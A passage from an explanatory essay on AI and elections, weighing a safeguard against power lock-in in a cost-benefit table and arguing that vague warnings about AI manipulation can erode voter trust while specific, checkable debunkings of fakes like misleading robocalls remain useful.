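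| Chance of lock-in without the safeguard | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit | Net benefit if the safeguard concentrates power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | −1.5 | −6.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 10% | 50 | 48 | 43 |

Reasonable experts could defend any of these three probabilities, and the right decision depends on which one is used. At 1%, the same safeguard is worth having only if it does not concentrate power. Audits, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government are therefore good places to start, since they cost relatively little and give more people information. They might not be enough if the risk is near 10%, which is the best argument for preparing stronger measures in advance, with time limits and judicial review already written into the law.

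### When warnings do harm

Warnings about AI in elections can also do damage. Before the 2026 midterms, Sarah Kreps warned that voters may stop believing genuine recordings and honest results if they keep hearing that nobody can tell what is real. The restaurant experiment offers some indirect support, because merely raising the subject of global democracy made experts gloomier about something unrelated. But it did not test warnings about AI or include ordinary voters.

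Failed predictions also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the election manipulation many people had expected from AI had not happened, and Simon and Altay reached a similar conclusion. If officials exaggerate the danger at every election, voters may ignore them when a serious attack comes.

Specific fakes are still worth exposing. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. When a phone call gives voters the wrong polling date, an election office can describe the call, explain how it knows the call is false and give the correct date. Voters can check that warning, whereas a general announcement that AI threatens the election mostly gives them a reason to doubt the result.
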